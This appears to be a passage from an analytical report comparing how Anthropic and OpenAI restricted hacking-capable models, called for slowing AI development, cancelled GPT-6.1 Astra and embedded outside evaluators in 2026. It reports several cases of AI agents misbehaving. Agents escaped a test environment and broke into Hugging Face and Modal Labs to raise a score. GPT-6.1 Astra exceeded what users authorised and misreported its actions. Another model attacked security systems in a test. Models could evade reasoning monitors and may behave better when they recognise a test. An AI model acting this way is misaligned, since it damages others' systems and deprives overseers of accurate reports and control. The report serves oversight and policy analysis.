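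Some of this increase probably came from spending rather than the model. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in computing credits to search for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. Partners' accounts are mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite researcher but had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said it had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was also using OpenAI's models.

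Fixing the flaws was much slower. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them (about 6%), according to Anthropic figures relayed on the blog of WaveSpeed, a software vendor. If maintainers had fixed all 97 since the announcement and continued at the same rate, they would need almost two more years to fix the rest. Anthropic now describes checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, and says it wants to shift its support toward that work.

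Slow patching is more dangerous when attackers have capable models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. An attacker with such a model could use a published flaw long before most organisations had installed the patch. This strengthens the case for keeping the model from attackers, but it also means finding more flaws doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them.

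The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had planned. Graham had expected at least six months before a rival released a similar model, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within a month that OpenAI was close. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. For the most dangerous uses, though, the head start lasted longer than the dates suggest, because both labs still withheld their most permissive versions from the public.

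If Anthropic had released a filtered version in April, defenders outside Glasswing would have had a better general model two months earlier, but they could not have used it for security work if its filters had resembled Fable 5's. The main benefit of waiting was that Anthropic did not have to rely on safeguards it did not yet trust. Waiting helped if the April filters would have failed, but outsiders can't test whether they would have.

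### Did Anthropic want the attention?

Anthropic sought publicity. It published a video of Amodei with the announcement, gave Axios an interview and briefed government agencies. Graham told Axios that "we need to talk publicly about this" because the security industry had to prepare. A lab would probably seek publicity whether it was sincerely worried and wanted to warn people or was looking for customers.

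The technology writer Om Malik objected to the name Mythos in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). He argued that the Greeks used *mythos* for a story that people accept rather than check, and that a company devoted to telling the truth about AI should not ask for that kind of belief. Malik has a point about the tone of some of Amodei's writing, which describes AI as an inevitable "rite of passage" for humanity. But a name is poor evidence of motive, and Anthropic had published a good deal that experts could check.

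As with GPT-2, journalists made the claim sound stronger than the lab had. A caption in Fortune's report on Fable 5, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), said that Anthropic had initially considered the model "too dangerous to release". The Decoder asked whether it really was. Anthropic itself said it wanted to give defenders time and needed better safeguards before a general release.

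Altman's charge implies that Anthropic exaggerated the danger to sell its products. No public evidence, such as internal messages, shows that it did. The outside tests weaken the charge because they confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about exploits. Anthropic may still have benefited, for instance by gaining influence from choosing which companies could use a powerful model. OpenAI was also using the danger to promote its products. Its 30 April statement warned that criminals were already using AI and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as part of the answer.

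### Google, Meta and open-weight models

Google took part in Project Glasswing as a user of its competitor's model. Neither Google nor Meta seems to have had a comparable model at the time. Epoch AI lists results for a set of realistic attacks built by the security company Irregular, in which a model scores only if it completes the whole task. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of the tasks, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

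Gemini 3 Pro was several months older than Mythos Preview, so this doesn't show how good Google's best unreleased model was. Still, if labs restrict models because of what the models can do, Google and Meta had little reason to follow Anthropic in April 2026. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is more informative, because both had a model that could take over the UK institute's simulated network.

As with the biology safeguards, developers of open-weight models, including many of the leading Chinese labs, cannot enforce vetting or filters, so they can only restrict a model effectively by not publishing it. OpenAI predicted in February that open-weight models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, and Anthropic warned in June that other companies might release models like Mythos without safeguards against misuse. Both labs therefore saw their restrictions as temporary protection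 that would lose much of its value once anyone could download a comparable model.

### The five checks

OpenAI has the better claim to having introduced vetted access first, and Anthropic to having first withheld an entire model, which OpenAI never copied. Anthropic's Mythos announcement may have affected the timing of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI announced a week later. But about two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a restricted product, which suggests that OpenAI had begun work on that product before the announcement.

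Their wording is less similar than in the military case, where OpenAI claimed the same red lines as Anthropic. Both labs talk about giving defenders an advantage, but such language is common in computer security, and OpenAI deliberately contrasted its programme with Anthropic's. The closest match is the term "trusted access programs", which OpenAI used in February and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was using for Anthropic's own programmes by November.

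Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI did. It had its best model ready for some customers and kept it from everyone else for nine weeks, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public for much of that time. The lost sales are difficult to estimate. Graham said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, which is hard to reconcile with the system card's statement that Anthropic decided not to release it. Mythos Preview would also have suited fewer customers because it was five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than that if its prices were above its computing costs. The restriction was still a more costly signal than withholding GPT-2, because Anthropic had a product to sell and a competitor ready to sell one instead.

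Outsiders could verify the danger better than in most of the earlier cases, largely because of the UK institute. Anthropic also made some of its secret claims checkable later by publishing hashes, short codes computed from a document, for its reports on unrepaired flaws. Anyone who later receives a report can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the same document in April. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainer. However, a hash can't show that a flaw is serious or that Anthropic's list contains no mistakes.

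The vetting is much harder to check. Neither lab has published how many applicants it rejects or how often approved users misuse its models. Outsiders also have to take the labs' word that partners' accounts are secure.

The restrictions lasted through 2026, although both labs widened access. In November, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, but security teams and life scientists could apply to use it, and the price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anthropic kept the restriction despite competition from OpenAI. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test in June, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the highest meaningful score on that test, so the difference may mean little, but customers could see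 that Anthropic had a serious rival.

When OpenAI released its update, US export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, which limited its ability to respond. Axios could not establish why the government had treated the two companies differently.

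## The calls to slow down and OpenAI's cancelled model, June to November 2026

Vetting limits who can use a model, but it doesn't slow work on the next one. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to say that this work might have to slow down. Their main worry was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Over the summer the two labs took turns making the boldest statement or taking the strictest measure. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse on safety tests than its predecessor.

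### The lead changed hands

Anthropic was the first to discuss a pause. Its *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on 4 June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark thought this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In one experiment, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an open problem in AI safety, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. People still chose the problem and the scoring method.

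Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Some reporters presented this as a stronger demand. The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune story, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also said the company was urging a global pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Anthropic favoured "unilaterally tapping the brakes". But Favaro and Clark had written that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which lab was in front.

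On 8 June Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Gizmodo presented their article as following Anthropic's, and the wording is similar. Anthropic wanted time for "societal structures and alignment research to keep up", and OpenAI wanted "societal resilience, safety, and alignment" to keep pace. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.)

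But OpenAI did not get the idea from Anthropic. In 2023, Altman proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects. OpenAI also called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). It published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) the day before Anthropic's article. OpenAI may still have hurried out its call for a body that could slow development, or worded it to match Anthropic's.

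On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a hacking test. A week later more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories at over 1,200.

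This was a joint statement, so it is hard to say that one lab copied another. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

OpenAI then took the lead in slowing its own work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Days later OpenAI said it was pausing some model work, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the labs as publicly diverging.

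They converged again in September. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Six days later, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

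Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He had already signed a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause. He also had a business interest in good relations with Anthropic, which rents a lot of computing capacity from him.

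### What the labs promised to do alone

The proposals sound alike, but they ask quite different things of the lab making them.

| Proposal | What the lab would do alone | What depends on others | Date, threshold or pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Clark, Anthropic, 4 June | Study how to verify a slowdown and organise discussions | Slowing or pausing, if other leading labs verifiably do the same | None named |
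| Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI, 8 June | Build an automated AI researcher | An international body able to slow development | March 2028, as a goal for automated research |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Nothing | US support for tools to slow automated research | None named |
| Pachocki, OpenAI, 6 September | Withhold further scaling "as needed" | Compulsory safety standards and international coordination | None named |
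| Amodei, Anthropic, 12 September | Admit embedded evaluators | Common limits among labs in democracies, then a global agreement | An extra year or two, as a hope; "pacing does not mean halting" |

Pachocki made the strongest promise to slow down unilaterally, but OpenAI would decide when that was necessary. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Three days later, Chris Lehane (2026) made a slightly more specific promise, tied to published thresholds. He wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough, as its Preparedness Framework already required.

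Anthropic's June promise was conditional. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it. They also wrote that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Neither their article nor the employees' statement set any of these rules. John Schulman, who signed the statement, wanted the labs to start designing such arrangements without waiting for the government.

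A conditional promise may still be useful. Suppose two labs each gain 3 units if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and its rival gets 4. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. But if each lab can see at once when the other speeds up, and will respond by speeding up too, neither can gain for long by breaking an agreement, so both do better by slowing down.

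Both Anthropic proposals recognise that verification is therefore essential. Favaro and Clark warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. SiliconANGLE (2026) raised the same difficulty about the international plan Altman put forward on 2 July. Amodei's outside evaluators were meant to help by watching a lab's training as well as its finished models. But until somebody can check, a lab with no intention of slowing down can safely promise to slow down if its rivals do.

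Amodei's outline of his plan did not specify how fast AI should improve. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast". This makes the promise hard to test, since Anthropic could release several new models a year and still say it was pacing itself.

### What OpenAI paused, and what both labs released

OpenAI had already stopped some training before Pachocki wrote his essay. On 20 July, it shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a large run on 28 August. In September, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

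The delay was real, but part of it was spent repairing systems that had failed. A company that had just discovered a break-in would need to secure its infrastructure even if it cared only about its own property. The August restrictions are better evidence of caution, because OpenAI imposed them after preliminary tests of Astra's capabilities, and Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over hacking.

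The restrictions did not slow OpenAI's work as a whole by much. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, which fell by only about 2%.

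Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose. OpenAI wanted to move a dangerous model into more secure surroundings, and it could do so without leaving its other chips idle. But moving the computing power to other models does much less to slow AI progress across the industry. The Next Web also pointed out that, on the day Pachocki called for caution, OpenAI announced that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked. Fortune (2026) reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

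Neither lab stopped releasing models.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical for hacking | Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and, for selected organisations, Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |
| 12 September | Altman agrees that labs must slow down | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 21–27 September | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna; says it will halt some training | |
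| 28 September | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra in use | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) noted that the two labs made their 1 September announcements within hours of each other. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said Astra's gradual release echoed Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. The resemblance is limited, because OpenAI planned to give paying customers most of Astra within days and restrict only its most advanced hacking abilities.

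OpenAI's training halt in late September came less than two weeks after Altman had backed Amodei. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the halt covered training OpenAI's top models on tasks that use external tools. Anthropic seems not to have reported a comparable delay, although its chief executive had made the more prominent call to slow down. Anthropic may have slowed some work privately, or had no model that needed the same treatment.

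Releases are an imperfect measure of pace. A lab may release a model it finished before it decided to slow down, and a small, cheap model may not advance the frontier. A lab can also make rapid progress without releasing anything. Five days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Recursive self-improvement would begin with models like that one, which the lab's researchers can use before customers have heard of them.

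The labs' lobbying is also part of their conduct. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Lehane wrote on 9 September that OpenAI had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. These accounts conflict, although a company can support audits in principle and still lobby against a strict version. Lehane endorsed four more California bills the same day and admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them.

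### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

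Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. One problem was that it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it reportedly tried to use external tools in unsafe ways. The other was that it did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

These faults are more serious together. If an agent deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user can restore them and watch it more closely next time, but if it reports that everything went well, the user may not find out until the backups are gone. The risk also grows as people give models longer tasks, which GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to handle better.

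OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about GPT-6 Astra, which it had released four weeks earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, it published results from a test that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra's results only in general terms. The Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had narrowly missed the standard or failed badly.

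A lab has less reason to publish a full system card for a model that nobody will use. But the figures would have been useful to other labs, which may be training models with the same faults. They would also have shown what standard OpenAI was applying, so that people could hold its next model to the same one.

Independent scientists welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on more decisions like it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release, and asked for independent oversight of such choices. He pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell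 a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He added that OpenAI's information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed by the wider campaign, saying, "The more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see." Newman-Griffis called for enforceable rules led by governments. The complaint fits some of the statements in the table above, but OpenAI had just made a change by giving up a planned product.

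It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so its customers lost an improvement rather than a whole product. But the news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a company would normally want to show off its next model. A careless lab could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning to check its work, and few customers would have known about the two tests. Releasing it might also have been expensive, because a model that exceeds its instructions can damage customers' systems and lead to lawsuits. Labs therefore have selfish reasons to prevent this kind of harm, as the chemical companies did with accidents.

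### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's customers waited less than seven weeks longer than planned, and for a better model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and Epoch AI published tests of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

It is hard to tell whether those weeks made the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, safer. That would require comparing it with the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the same tests, and OpenAI described the cancelled model's results only in general terms. GPT-6 Astra had already done well on OpenAI's own tests, so even good results for GPT-6.2 Astra might not be due to the cancellation.

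In September, Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared might not remove the cause. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI can partly check for this by reading the model's written reasoning, but it reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers told them to try. Good test results are therefore only limited evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

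On 24 November Axios reported that some staff in the industry still doubted whether unreleased models could be released safely. Their doubts suggest that OpenAI's decision in September had not settled the problem, and that the labs' promises might soon be tested again. But these staff may know only part of the evidence, and their doubts do not show that a lab will hold a model back.

### Alarm, share offerings and pressure from staff

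The summer's security incidents are the simplest explanation for what the labs did from late July on. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own, and admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. If both labs had seen their agents break out of tests, each had its own reason to worry, regardless of what the other did.

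The incidents can't explain the June statements, which came first. Both labs said in June that AI was taking over more of their research. That change is another shared cause, but it does not explain why they published within four days of each other.

A more cynical explanation is that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and an article claiming that a company's AI may soon build its own successors is likely to interest investors. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June article. But a promise to slow down should worry the same investors, because slower progress could mean lower sales. The theory also can't explain why OpenAI was the lab that stopped training in August, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares too.

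The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei did not propose either in his outline. Still, a coordinated slowdown could help the leading companies, because they would keep their lead while spending less to defend it. Amodei wrote that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for a lab to accept such an agreement, and a reason not to treat its support as a sacrifice. No public evidence, such as internal messages, shows that the share offering motivated the essay.

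Employees may have had more influence. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei published his essay four days later.

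Berkowitz thought Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon, and Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over several months. Pachocki's essay came out two days before Coxon resigned. The July statement shows that the worry was common among staff, but it is weak evidence that staff pressured their leaders, since Amodei and other leaders signed it too. Coxon's resignation may have affected the date of Amodei's essay more than its content.

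The labs also knew that the US government might not agree to a slowdown. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A lab risks little by asking for a slowdown if it expects the government to refuse. But the Trump administration did sign a voluntary accord with leading labs on 29 September, so the requests had some chance of success.

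### The five checks

Anthropic and OpenAI each moved first on different steps. Anthropic was first to call for a way to pause, but OpenAI had already proposed international control. OpenAI was first to stop training and first to promise that it would do so alone. Anthropic then offered to embed evaluators, and Altman matched the offer within hours. His response is the clearest imitation in this episode, and Amodei had openly requested it.

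Amodei and Altman also used the same phrase, "pacing the frontier". Employees had used it in July, in a statement that OpenAI helped draft. Amodei made it his title in September and linked to the statement, and Altman repeated it when he agreed with Amodei. A joint campaign would produce a shared slogan like this, so it is weak evidence of who copied whom.

OpenAI made the larger visible sacrifice, because it delayed Astra and gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's statements of June and September did not by themselves require it to delay a model. Admitting evaluators could prove damaging if they found something embarrassing, but their access was still only a promise on 12 September.

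Outsiders could verify little about the slowdowns. OpenAI chose which figures on computing power to publish, and only it knew how GPT-6.1 Astra had scored, though outsiders could see that the model never went on sale. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell from the public record whether its research had slowed.

OpenAI's first training pause lasted two weeks, and it restarted the large run in less than six weeks. OpenAI said it resumed because it had met its new security requirements, which is a legitimate reason to end a pause. The later halt and the cancellation show that it was willing to stop again while Anthropic kept releasing models. Both labs had new flagship models in use by the end of November, and neither had publicly said how slow properly paced frontier development would be.

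## Outside evaluators inside the labs, October to December 2026

Amodei and Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November, but the two were quite different.

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for weeks or months and can study how the lab trains, uses and monitors its models. Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

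### What each lab agreed to

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

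OpenAI chose four groups and gave each a narrower task, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping monitor and debug training.

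| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; METR and Goodfire as well |
| Access | About the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, records and documents chosen for each task |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed with OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
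| Money | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for its computing |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

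Anthropic offers more on most of these terms, especially redaction, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. But it gives this access only to METR. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI gives more in other respects. It uses a wider range of specialists, and it has promised Transluce direct access to at least one internal-only model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

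A narrow task can also be an advantage. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research recommended that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims, which should produce clearer answers than a general review. But evaluators may miss a problem that neither they nor the lab thought to check for.

Conversations with employees could reveal such problems, but OpenAI restricts these conversations. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo Research would have to find that in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could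 report the refusal publicly and explain how it limited the evaluation's conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx also thought only two of the groups were allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

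### OpenAI's preparations began before October

OpenAI had begun preparing before the first announcement, although the month between the two makes it look like an imitator. On 22 September it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles included giving a lab time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A week later Apollo Research wrote that it had spent a couple of months taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but it did not say at which lab.

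This doesn't show when OpenAI's negotiations with the four groups began, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic's October announcement prompted them. Altman's September promise is a much better candidate for imitation.

Anthropic had also begun part of what it was promising. METR's access began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

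Both labs had also worked with outside testers before October's announcement. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR had also examined the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI by then, although it published its OpenAI study a week after the announcement.

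The Hugging Face attack is a plausible common cause here too, since Apollo Research seems to have started preparing around the time OpenAI disclosed the attack.

### When every lab needs an auditor

On 29 September, before either lab had announced its arrangement, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors before the standards are ready.

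Illinois will go further by making audits a legal requirement from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the state's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

These rules make outside review a weaker sign of care, because even a careless lab now needs an auditor if it has signed the accord. Customers would have to compare the terms of each review, including whether the auditor spends a week reading the company's policies or months with its training records, and whether the auditor can publish what the company refused to show.

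The public may still gain, because even a weak audit could find faults at a lab that would otherwise not be audited. But the accord could have the same weakness as the chemical industry's certification if auditors only confirm that each lab has a safety team and a set of controls.

The accord probably explains part of OpenAI's programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thought OpenAI had plausibly met the accord but not the promise, which was much stronger. He also praised OpenAI for acting when nobody was forcing it to. No law required the programme, but OpenAI had just signed an accord with the president and had some reason to be seen keeping it.

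Google and Meta had let outsiders test their internal models before the accord. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* lists both, with Anthropic and OpenAI, as companies that gave METR this access early in 2026. The four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report. SpaceX was not one of them. Google, Meta and SpaceX now have the same December deadline, but hiring an auditor does not require them to give anyone the access METR has at Anthropic.

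### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published the most informative results so far. Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

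METR also made its own estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It relied on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

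METR agreed in a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside opinion is most useful on this question because a lab has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold.

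But readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said they left readers depending on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

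For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR's access had begun in August, so older terms may have applied. The older terms certainly applied to an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic removed nothing from it, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Under the October terms, the METR assessment might not have revealed much more about the pace of research, since information about model architectures is still a protected category.

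OpenAI's new assessors have had less time. Transluce was due to start in early December, and Apollo Research's pilot runs for four months, so their main findings are unlikely to appear before 2027.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

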